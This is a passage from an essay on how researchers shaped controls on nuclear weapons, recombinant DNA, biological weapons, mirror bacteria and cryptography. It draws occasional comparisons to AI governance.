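The same Act made much of their subject secret by default. It created a legal category, "Restricted Data", covering information on atomic weapons, the production of materials for them and nuclear power. Ordinarily an official has to decide to classify a document, but this information was "born secret". A physicist's new idea about bomb design was restricted from the moment she had it until the commission released it. Civilians now ran the programme, but its secrecy rules in many ways reinforced the army's.

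Few scientists had asked for complete openness, so they did not exactly lose on this point. News in February 1946 that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project also strengthened the case for secrecy. It helped to defeat a more ambitious plan, supported by Bohr and some other scientists, for an international body to control nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States presented a version of this idea, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports two complementary explanations of the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) list Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The scientists' idea had become an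 official proposal, but American scientists had few ways to persuade the Soviet government to accept it.

### The hydrogen bomb and the price of dissent

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, had the clearance, prestige and formal position that Szilard lacked in 1945. After the first Soviet atomic test, the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more destructive weapon that uses nuclear fusion, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

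Access was not enough, even for the most eminent scientists in the field. The Soviet test had made restraint look dangerous, rivalries between branches of the armed forces shaped the debate, and other physicists, including Teller, wanted the bomb. Scientists had been able to appeal to Congress and the public in 1946, but the committee gave its advice in secret, so its members could not easily do the same when the president's other advisers disagreed.

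Dissent was also becoming dangerous. Soon after the Atomic Energy Act passed, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the House Committee on Un-American Activities began to target the Federation of Atomic Scientists, using selective leaks and publicised hearings to suggest that its members were communist sympathisers. Over the next decade, anti-communist investigations affected nuclear physicists, particularly younger ones, more than members of any other academic discipline. Classification made it harder for them to defend themselves, because officials often cited national security to deny their lawyers information.

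In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after hearings before an AEC security board. Aidinoff and Kaiser say such cases had long been routine by then. The Nuclear Museum says that several scientists were investigated because they opposed thermonuclear weapons, and suggests that Szilard's petition had contributed to the military's distrust of scientists.

Nobody can count the objections that scientists kept to themselves after Oppenheimer lost his clearance, but they had a clear incentive to stay quiet. The government controlled the whole weapons field, so a physicist who lost clearance lost access to all of it, and Oppenheimer's fame had not protected him. The risk was greatest for the scientists who knew most about the weapons, whose warnings would have been most useful.

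### Missile defence and the test ban

By the 1960s scientists had regained some influence over nuclear policy. The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scientists had argued openly about radioactive fallout, which reached ordinary families, and they had sympathisers among President John F. Kennedy's advisers. The treaty also allowed the weapons laboratories to continue testing underground, and scientists probably won support for it more easily because it left the military's main programme intact.

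The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the more impressive case, because it restricted a weapon that many in the armed forces wanted. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming missiles, but critics pointed out that they could leave both sides less safe. A country with good defences might strike first and rely on them to stop whatever missiles its rival had left. The rival would then have to build more missiles to be sure of retaliating.

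The political scientist Emanuel Adler gave an influential account of how this idea spread through an epistemic community of experts. The community had agreed goals and links with officials and Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas note that it also included social scientists, framed the public debate in ethical terms and changed how policymakers thought about deterrence. Much of the argument concerned strategy, which people could discuss without weapons designs, so classification hampered it less than it hampered the debate over the hydrogen bomb.

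There are two simpler explanations. Missile defence was expensive, and an attacker could often defeat it more cheaply by adding warheads. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving in the period known as détente, and leaders on both sides wanted to sign agreements. Research on a related treaty supports the view that the superpowers' interests came first. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

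These explanations account for different things. Cost gives a government a reason to build fewer interceptors, but a government could do that without a treaty. Détente explains why the two governments were willing to sign something, but not why they chose to limit defences, which most people would consider the safest kind of weapon. Adler's account explains that choice, but it explains the timing less well, because experts had been making the case for years before 1972. Most likely, scientists supplied the idea and governments adopted it once it suited them. The scientists still had influence if, without them, the two sides would have limited something else or nothing.

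### Civilian reactors

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, with what Aidinoff and Kaiser call mixed results. This brought commercial interests into nuclear policy, mostly through the government itself, because the AEC now had to promote the new industry as well as regulate its safety. An official who publicised a serious safety problem would damage an industry that his own agency was trying to build.

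The conflict became public in the early 1970s, when the AEC held hearings on emergency core cooling systems. These systems are supposed to flood a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant, because the fuel stays hot enough to melt even after the chain reaction stops. Critics from outside the AEC questioned its witnesses at length, and engineers at the AEC and its laboratories disclosed doubts that the systems would work as predicted. Some of their superiors had shown little interest in these doubts before, but the hearings gave outsiders a way to get them on the record.

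Congress later abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The hearings contributed to this by damaging the AEC's credibility and making the case for separating promotion from regulation clearer. But worries about energy supplies had also given the government a reason to gather its energy research into one new agency, which it could hardly do without changing the AEC. The engineers' testimony probably did more to secure a separate agency for safety regulation than to bring about the reorganisation.

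### Did secrecy do more harm than good?

According to Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organisations and weaken the trust that cooperation requires. The events of 1945 fit their claim well. Groves decided which objections went up the chain of command, and few people outside the project knew enough to ask whether any were missing. The government employed some of the world's best physicists but heard from only a handful of them on the most important question they had raised.

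Secrecy also failed in its main purpose against the Soviet Union, which built an atomic bomb within a few years of the war, roughly as Franck and his colleagues had predicted. Toby Ord (2022), whose work Hatz also reviews, emphasises that Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security, and he expects that the main ideas in AI would leak to rivals even under precautions as strict as those at Los Alamos. Aidinoff and Kaiser go further and suggest that excessive secrecy arguably accelerated the arms race. That is harder to establish, because the Soviet government had strong reasons to want the bomb whatever the Americans published.

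The case for secrecy rests mainly on the carbon measurement. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite it in discussing whether governments should be able to classify AI research. They also quote Fermi, who had strongly resisted secrecy. In remarks that *Physics Today* published in 1955, after his death, he recalled that secrecy "was not started by generals" but by physicists. The example is a good one, but the Americans' silence would have achieved little if German scientists had measured carbon correctly.

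Mark and Scher add that only nine states are confirmed to have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having one. They suggest that classification may have contributed indirectly to this. It probably did slow some countries down. But building a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large industrial plants to produce and which governments have tried to control, so one cannot tell from the small number of nuclear states how much secrecy helped.

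*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of Aidinoff and Kaiser's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been sufficient. Breit's committee is a partial exception. It withheld particular results temporarily, and the physicists who needed them could still read the papers. The later secrecy system covered whole areas of science indefinitely, and officials also used it against political opinions. A government can keep a measurement secret without suppressing a memorandum on foreign policy, but technical secrets and political opinions can't always be separated. The officers at Oak Ridge, for example, had a point when they said Szilard's petition would reveal the bomb.

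Applying these lessons to AI requires care. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, AI is digital and hard to detect, private organisations do much of the research, experts disagree more about the risks, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably. She argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it is informative to find out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

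Two differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter most for researchers' influence. First, physical controls on uranium and plutonium reinforced nuclear secrecy, whereas someone who steals a trained AI model can copy it like any other file, although running it may take expensive chips. Second, an American physicist who fell out with the government after 1946 could not take her weapons expertise to a competitor, while an AI researcher who falls out with one company can often join another, start her own or return to a university. The AI researcher therefore has more freedom to object than Szilard's co-signers did.

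## What did commercial value do to the control of genetic engineering?

Genetic engineering is a better test of the effect of commercial value than nuclear weapons are. When biologists first worried about it, in the early 1970s, it had no products and depended mostly on public grants. Ten years later, investors were buying shares in genetic engineering companies, and the US government had removed most of the restrictions that biologists had asked for. The timing alone doesn't show that commercial pressure caused the change, because some of the biologists who had asked for the restrictions also campaigned to loosen them, and they had learned more about the risks in the meantime.

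### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it as it divides and may make the protein that an added gene encodes. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the bacterium *E. coli* would reproduce the virus's DNA.

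*E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack heard about the plan when Mertz took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and he phoned Berg to object. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). SV40 had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, so it was reasonable to worry about exposing people to it. Berg consulted other scientists and dropped the experiment.

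In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed that bacteria could copy spliced genes. Scientists at a conference that June voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to chair a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might spread toxin genes, antibiotic resistance or the DNA of tumour viruses. It also urged the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting.

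According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, nobody is known to have broken this moratorium. Szilard's pact of 1939 had collapsed when one laboratory published. Berg's committee had an easier task because it asked for a short delay to a few kinds of experiment and did not ask anyone to hide results. A laboratory that broke the moratorium would also have exposed itself as soon as it published.

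The committee invited about 150 people to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. Sixty came from outside the United States, and 16 were reporters who agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended. The participants replaced the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk, but kept a ban on the most worrying experiments. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted their draft as interim rules as soon as the conference ended.

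Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that Asilomar mattered most for how it defined the problem. Participants treated the hazards as a technical matter for biomedical researchers to settle. The organisers had left biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Biologists had unusual influence at this point because they chose the subject and wrote the first rules.

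### How containment worked

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and set containment requirements for the rest. Physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, had four levels.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with open benches, where staff disinfect surfaces daily and may still pipette by mouth |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, no pipetting by mouth and a steriliser in the building |
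| P3 | Controlled access, air that flows inward and safety cabinets for work with open vessels |
| P4 | A sealed, isolated facility with air locks, where staff change clothes and shower before they leave |

Biological containment relies on organisms that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Time's *Doomsday* described strains of *E. coli* so disabled that they would die almost instantly outside their special broth. The lowest grade, EK1, used ordinary vectors in K-12, a strain that laboratories had used for decades. A vector is the DNA that carries a new gene into the bacterium, often a small ring called a plasmid. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the added DNA outside laboratory conditions. For EK3, tests in animals or people had to confirm this result.

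The two kinds of barrier multiply each other's effect. Suppose one cell in a million escapes from the room and one escaped cell in 100 million preserves the added DNA. If the two failures are independent, about one cell in 10^14 would do both. Researchers could therefore trade one kind of containment for the other. Experiments with random pieces of primate DNA needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, while the same experiments with rat DNA needed P3 with EK2.

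### Why the guidelines did not bind companies

NIH funds research and does not regulate industry, so it could attach conditions to its grants but had no authority over companies that took none. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, did not want it to become a regulatory agency. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he stresses the difference between guidelines and regulations, which have more of the force of law. According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to follow the guidelines, and most companies chose to follow them too.

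Losing a grant was a serious threat to academics. NIH and Harvard investigated Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School over missing paperwork, and his grants for recombinant DNA research stopped for five months before the inquiries cleared him. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without authorisation, and several of his grants were ended early. Companies faced no equivalent penalty. They also had a reason to tell NIH little, because the agency had limited power to protect trade secrets they submitted.

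Control through grants can fail completely if the research moves elsewhere. From 1980 the US government in effect stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation, and private clinics carried on with it. Cook-Deegan quotes the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, which concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct way to influence the field.

### Why Congress passed no law

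By early 1977 most people involved expected a federal law. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits had urged President Gerald Ford to extend the NIH guidelines to private research, and a committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a statute. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already suspended their P3 research at the city council's request while a citizens' board studied the risks. In February 1977 the council let the research resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, Time reported.

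Fredrickson counts 12 bills on genetic engineering in the Congress of 1977–78. Kennedy's bill would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. A milder House bill would have extended NIH's safety requirements to private research for two years, Zimmerman explained to members in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. Committees in both chambers approved major bills, but neither chamber debated one on the floor.

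Scientists campaigned hard against the stricter bills. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that some of the campaigners had been among the first to raise the alarm, but new findings had since convinced them that the research could be completely safe. In October 1977, one of the scientists behind the 1974 moratorium wrote that experts on infectious disease agreed almost unanimously that a bit of foreign DNA could not turn the weakened K-12 strain into a dangerous germ. Some of these scientists still wanted uniform rules and drafted a proposal for the health department to apply NIH's guidelines to everyone, using its existing powers over disease-causing organisms.

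Universities also worried that each city might write its own rules. Harvard lobbied for preemption, a clause that would let the federal law displace local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment softened the language on federal standards. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Other supporters of legislation opposed preemption just as strongly, so those who wanted a law could not agree on one.

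Fredrickson writes that legislators' enthusiasm cooled steadily after the scientists' appeals. The appeals probably changed the outcome, because many people had expected a law, but they worked partly because the evidence had become more reassuring and the bill's supporters were divided. Commercial value explains less of the outcome, since biologists with no products to sell also wanted to finish their experiments and disliked the prospect of licences and inspectors.

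### Genentech and the insulin race

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Under an agreement with the health department, a university could grant exclusive rights only if it showed that licensing several companies was infeasible. Stanford licensed the method widely, so the patent made money without giving any one company control of the field. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the RAC, discusses the patent in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

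Insulin was an obvious first product because people with diabetes depended on supplies from slaughtered pigs and cattle. At UCSF, Axel Ullrich set out to clone the rat insulin gene by isolating it and copying it in bacteria. In January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved a new plasmid from UCSF called pBR322, but researchers were not supposed to use it until the NIH director had also certified it. Ullrich heard about the approval by telephone through another laboratory. He had been in the country for six months, and Cook-Deegan concludes that he did not realise approval and certification were different. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

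According to a later inquiry, the laboratory learned of the problem at a meeting on 4 February. Ullrich still had the bacteria on 2 March, when he confirmed that the cloning had worked. He destroyed them on 19 March, after his head of department had spoken to an NIH official. He then repeated the experiment with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April. On 23 May the laboratory's leaders announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene and did not mention the earlier attempt. The journal *Science* revealed that attempt in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules.

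The violation endangered nobody. The plasmid pBR322 was technically safer than the one Ullrich used instead, and NIH certified it in July. But the case showed how little NIH could do to police competing laboratories. Its office for recombinant DNA had a director and one other employee, kept few records of telephone calls, and learned from a journalist that the university's report was inadequate. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case relied on facts that the official inquiries had missed, although an appeals court later reversed his finding of misconduct by the university.

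Genentech's scientists chose to build genes chemically instead of taking them from animals. This method needed less containment because it carried less risk of copying unknown and possibly harmful DNA. In 1977 Boyer's laboratory used a synthetic gene to make somatostatin, a small human hormone. NIH received no safety agreement for the experiment because Genentech had paid for it by contract. In September 1978 the company announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria. That same month a Harvard team that wanted to clone the natural human gene had to travel to a military laboratory in England to find P4 facilities. Genentech gained from both private money and a safer technique, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

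### How NIH loosened the guidelines

The first revision took two years, partly because the 1976 guidelines had no procedure for changing them. Later ones came quickly.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exemptions for many experiments, less containment for others and a procedure for further revisions |
| January 1980 | Less physical containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used |
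| November 1980 | Less containment for more host organisms and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption of research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | A further revision that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money and required prior review of certain experiments |

By 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, wanted to relax the guidelines further. He and Allan Campbell proposed making them a voluntary code with no penalties. The RAC preferred a proposal from Susan Gottesman, who chaired its working group on the revision, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory.

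Genetic engineering was attracting a lot of money around 1980. In June of that year, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. Congress made it easier for universities to own patents on federally funded inventions, and Genentech first sold shares to the public that October. A Senate bill that would have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work did not pass. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the RAC their plans for large-scale production, and its members had to decide whether to close meetings to protect trade secrets.

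### New evidence or commercial competition?

The evidence about risk improved considerably. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists reviewed what they knew about the K-12 strain of *E. coli* and concluded that it was unlikely to cause epidemics. NIH then tested the kind of experiment that had alarmed Pollack. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the mice either stayed uninfected or became infected far less readily than mice exposed to the virus itself.

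This explains why scientists changed their minds in 1977, when there was almost nothing to sell, and why NIH relaxed the rules for K-12 first. Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months of their release. Some of the "new" evidence was already familiar to specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. He regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted more of these specialists.

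The evidence explains the extent of the relaxation less well. The most thorough studies covered a feeble strain of E. coli, K-12, but NIH also lowered containment for other hosts. The original guidelines had generally barred cultures larger than 10 litres. Companies needed much larger ones, and the RAC set standards that allowed them. The demand for this change was commercial, although reassuring results with K-12 made it easier to defend.

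Wright therefore argues that the science did not by itself determine policy, because much uncertainty remained throughout and officials could have responded to it in several ways. She attributes the policy they chose to the growing biotechnology industry, biologists' new ties to it, fear of foreign competition and a political climate that favoured deregulation. She compares the United States with Britain, where trade unions representing laboratory workers had seats on the advisory committee. British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. After 1978, concern about competitiveness overcame the unions' reservations and the two countries' policies converged.

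But the reassuring evidence also reached both countries at about the same time, so it could have produced the same convergence. Wright's explanation is also weaker for the events of 1977 and 1982. Scientists turned against legislation in 1977, before the boom. In 1982, at the height of commercial excitement, the RAC rejected Baltimore's proposal to make the rules voluntary, which suggests that commerce alone did not decide the matter.

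New evidence probably explains most of the early relaxation of the rules, and commercial competition explains more of how quickly and broadly they were relaxed later. NIH would have relaxed the K-12 rules even without an industry, but it would have had less reason to relax the rules for other organisms quickly or to approve industrial vats.

Biologists as a group kept their influence in Leung's second phase, in which private capital arrives. They helped to obtain strict rules, then helped to defeat a statute and loosen the rules. But the aims of the most influential biologists changed. Many molecular biologists had become consultants, executives or shareholders by then, and their financial interests are hard to separate from their honest reassessment of the risks. Researchers who still favoured strict controls lost influence to colleagues with more allies.

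Over the longer term, commercial growth also reduced the share of research covered by conditions on federal grants, such as NIH's. According to figures that Walters cites, federal spending on health research roughly doubled between 1986 and 1995, to $13.4 billion, while industry's tripled to $18.6 billion.

### Renouncing biological weapons in 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had advised the US arms control agency since 1963. He also knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, from Harvard and could make his case to him directly. Meselson argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

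Many officials already doubted that biological weapons were useful, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. But field trials in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could cover large areas, and military leaders wanted to keep some capability. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review of the policy, and the public was angry about chemical weapons after thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah in 1968. Nixon might well have cut the programme without Meselson, but Meselson helped make the case that giving up the weapons completely served American interests better than keeping a smaller arsenal. No industry had a market to defend, which removed one likely source of opposition.

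The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Ten years later the RAC considered whether to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA in weapons and decided that the convention already covered it. By then the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was secretly running a huge biological weapons programme. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, which might have exposed the programme.

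### The failed inspection protocol of 2001

From 1995, member states negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. Drug and biotechnology companies feared that visitors would learn about their production strains and manufacturing methods, and the main American drug industry association opposed routine visits. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft, saying it would do little to catch cheats and would put confidential business information and biodefence work at risk.

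Industry's worries contributed to the failure but probably did not decide it. The draft let governments limit what visitors could see, and several European countries with large drug companies supported it. The American chemical industry, which also had secrets to protect, had backed the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. George W. Bush's administration had other reasons to object. It wanted to protect secret biodefence projects, some of which the *New York Times* revealed that September. It also doubted that inspections could work, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use similar equipment.

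The companies may have had more effect earlier, while negotiators were still writing the text. Each concession to confidentiality made visits less intrusive and so less likely to find anything. That made it easier for the US government to dismiss the finished protocol as ineffective.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which interest drug developers because their reversed shape makes them slow for the body to break down. For the same reason, immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

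In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell. The group thought that building one was at least ten years away, and they wanted research on mirror-image drugs to continue.

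Scientists discussed the warning at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Such recommendations bind nobody unless funders or governments adopt them. Researchers also disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict. Some wanted to stop before anyone built a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins, because building one would bring a mirror cell much closer. But a mirror ribosome could also make drug ingredients more cheaply. Scientists could oppose mirror bacteria and lose little, because the bacteria have no product and no company depends on them, whereas restricting the ribosome would mean giving up something that companies might soon want.

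## Why did cryptographers prevail over the intelligence agencies?

Biologists who wanted strict controls lost ground to colleagues with allies in industry. In cryptography, the government wanted controls, and most researchers who joined the dispute opposed them, with growing support from companies. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University introduced in 1976, lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over a line that others can tap. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to control it because strong encryption available to the public could make those communications unreadable.

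### The fight over publication

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publishing papers on encryption might break the law on arms exports. The institute had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference where his group would speak. Journalists at *Science* found out that Meyer worked for the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if a court convicted him, the university could neither pay his fine nor go to jail for him. Because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, Hellman presented his students' papers while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a Senate committee found that Meyer had written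 on his own initiative.

In 1978 the NSA itself used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. The agency had secrecy orders imposed on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Carl Nicolai, an independent inventor. Reason's *Data Privacy* dates the order on Nicolai's voice scrambler to April, six months after he applied. Davida went public, his chancellor accused the NSA of obstructing academic freedom, and the press took up Nicolai's case. The agency withdrew both orders.

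Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, also sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptography research. According to an internal NSA history, his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration was concerned about academic freedom. The desire for freer trade was therefore already helping the researchers, although few companies sold encryption.

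Inman then asked for voluntary cooperation. The American Council on Education set up a study group of academics and NSA staff, which considered compulsory review of cryptography papers and rejected it. In 1981 the group instead recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send the NSA a copy of a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would have to return the paper promptly and explain any objections, which the author could ignore. Davida, the only member to vote against the scheme, feared that it would lead to compulsory review and hold back related fields such as computer engineering, according to Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*.

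The scheme was weaker than the one physicists had run in 1940, when editors held back papers until a committee had seen them. It was also milder than Davida had feared. Many academics took part, and Leung reports that the NSA suggested changes to fewer than 10% of the papers it received. The agency sometimes helped researchers avoid secrecy orders or get them lifted.

In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox to withhold a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer who objected leaked the paper, and the computer scientist John Gilmore distributed it online. The NSA then dropped its request. Inman recalled that the review system lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as uses of cryptography multiplied.

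### Grants and standards

The NSA had more success influencing research funding than silencing researchers. The National Science Foundation, the main funder of public research on cryptography, let the agency review grant proposals. One came from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used the money to develop RSA, the first practical public-key system, with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. According to the NSA's history, the agency missed the threat because his wording was so general. Funders seldom have to explain a rejection, so it is hard to know how much research the NSA prevented.

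The NSA could also exert control through technical standards, because companies prefer to build what the government has approved. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses came to use widely. The NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and compromised with IBM on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every possible key, so the compromise made an exhaustive search 256 times easier than with 64 bits. Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a stronger standard and lost. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke DES with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

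Companies could lose such disputes too. In 1991 the government proposed an NSA-designed standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Most of the market preferred RSA. More than 100 companies, trade associations and individuals commented, the great majority critically, but the government adopted the standard in 1994.

### The Clipper chip

By then the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Justice Department, worried that encryption would defeat wiretaps, had joined the NSA's effort (Banisar, *Stopping Science*). On 16 April 1993 the White House announced what it called a voluntary programme to protect telephone calls while preserving police access, according to a report by a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994). The programme relied on a device called the Clipper chip and on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy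 of the encryption key.

Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of it into two parts and gave each part to a different agency. When two people made a call, their chips encrypted it with a temporary key and sent a short block of data. The block contained the chip's serial number and the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both parts of the chip's key, decrypt the temporary key and listen. To stop people from sending a useless block, the receiving chip verified a 16-bit checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.

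In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a way around this. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 values, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could have a computer try random blocks until the chip accepted one, and would then have strong encryption that the police couldn't unlock. Other engineers could repeat the test, so officials could not dismiss it as a difference of opinion about privacy. But the search was too slow for an ordinary phone call, and a longer checksum would have made it much harder, so the attack did not show that the idea was unworkable.

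Clipper was unpopular before Blaze published. Of 320 public comments, all but two were negative, and about 80% of respondents to a poll opposed it. A petition from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gathered nearly 50,000 signatures. Opponents objected to the escrow, and companies doubted that foreign customers would buy equipment that American officials could unlock. The opponents did not claim that the cipher was weak, since an independent panel led by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning had confirmed its strength. The government adopted the standard anyway, but the devices sold poorly. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 from AT&T, and other customers bought fewer than 8,000.

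A second plan, in 1996, would have left the keys with private "trusted third parties". Some of the world's leading cryptographers replied in 1997 with a paper on the technical risks of any such system. The 1996 plan also attracted few users.

### How the export controls fell

Export law remained the government's main restriction on encryption. American companies could sell strong products at home but generally only weak ones abroad. Many made a single weak version for both markets, so the controls also reduced security inside the United States. Many other industrialised countries controlled encryption exports too, but foreign buyers still had alternatives to American products. One count in the early 1990s found 288 cryptographic products made in the United States and 210 made elsewhere.

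In November 1993, Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to relax the controls. She dropped it after Vice President Al Gore wrote to her shortly before a vote and promised a new proposal from the administration. Industry support was not enough to get the bill through Congress.

That same month Congress requested an independent study, published as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Kenneth Dam, a law professor, chaired the committee, whose members included a banker and a retired NSA official. The committee found that the controls had hurt American companies and weakened the encryption in many products sold at home, and recommended that the government relax them and promote wide commercial use of encryption. Most of the members had obtained security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy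 sensibly without the classified details. This made it harder for officials to claim that anyone who saw the secret evidence would agree with them.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the export controls in court. As a graduate student in California, he had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it, but the rules required a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rules restrained speech in violation of the First Amendment. A district court agreed, as did an appeals panel in 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that controls on encryption might affect the constitutional rights of everyone who could benefit from it. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. A judge in Washington had ruled for the government in a similar case. The litigation increased the pressure on officials but did not settle the constitutional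 question.

In September 1998 the administration allowed companies to export strong encryption to their foreign subsidiaries. In January 2000 it lifted most of the remaining restrictions on retail products.

### Would the researchers have won without the companies?

The disputes had different results, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Dispute | What the NSA's critics wanted | Position of companies | Result |
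|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 1970s | A longer key | IBM accepted a shorter one | The critics lost |
| Publication, 1977–81 | Freedom to publish | Little involvement | The critics won, with voluntary review |
| Signature standard, 1991–94 | RSA | Mostly opposed to the NSA's design | The critics lost |
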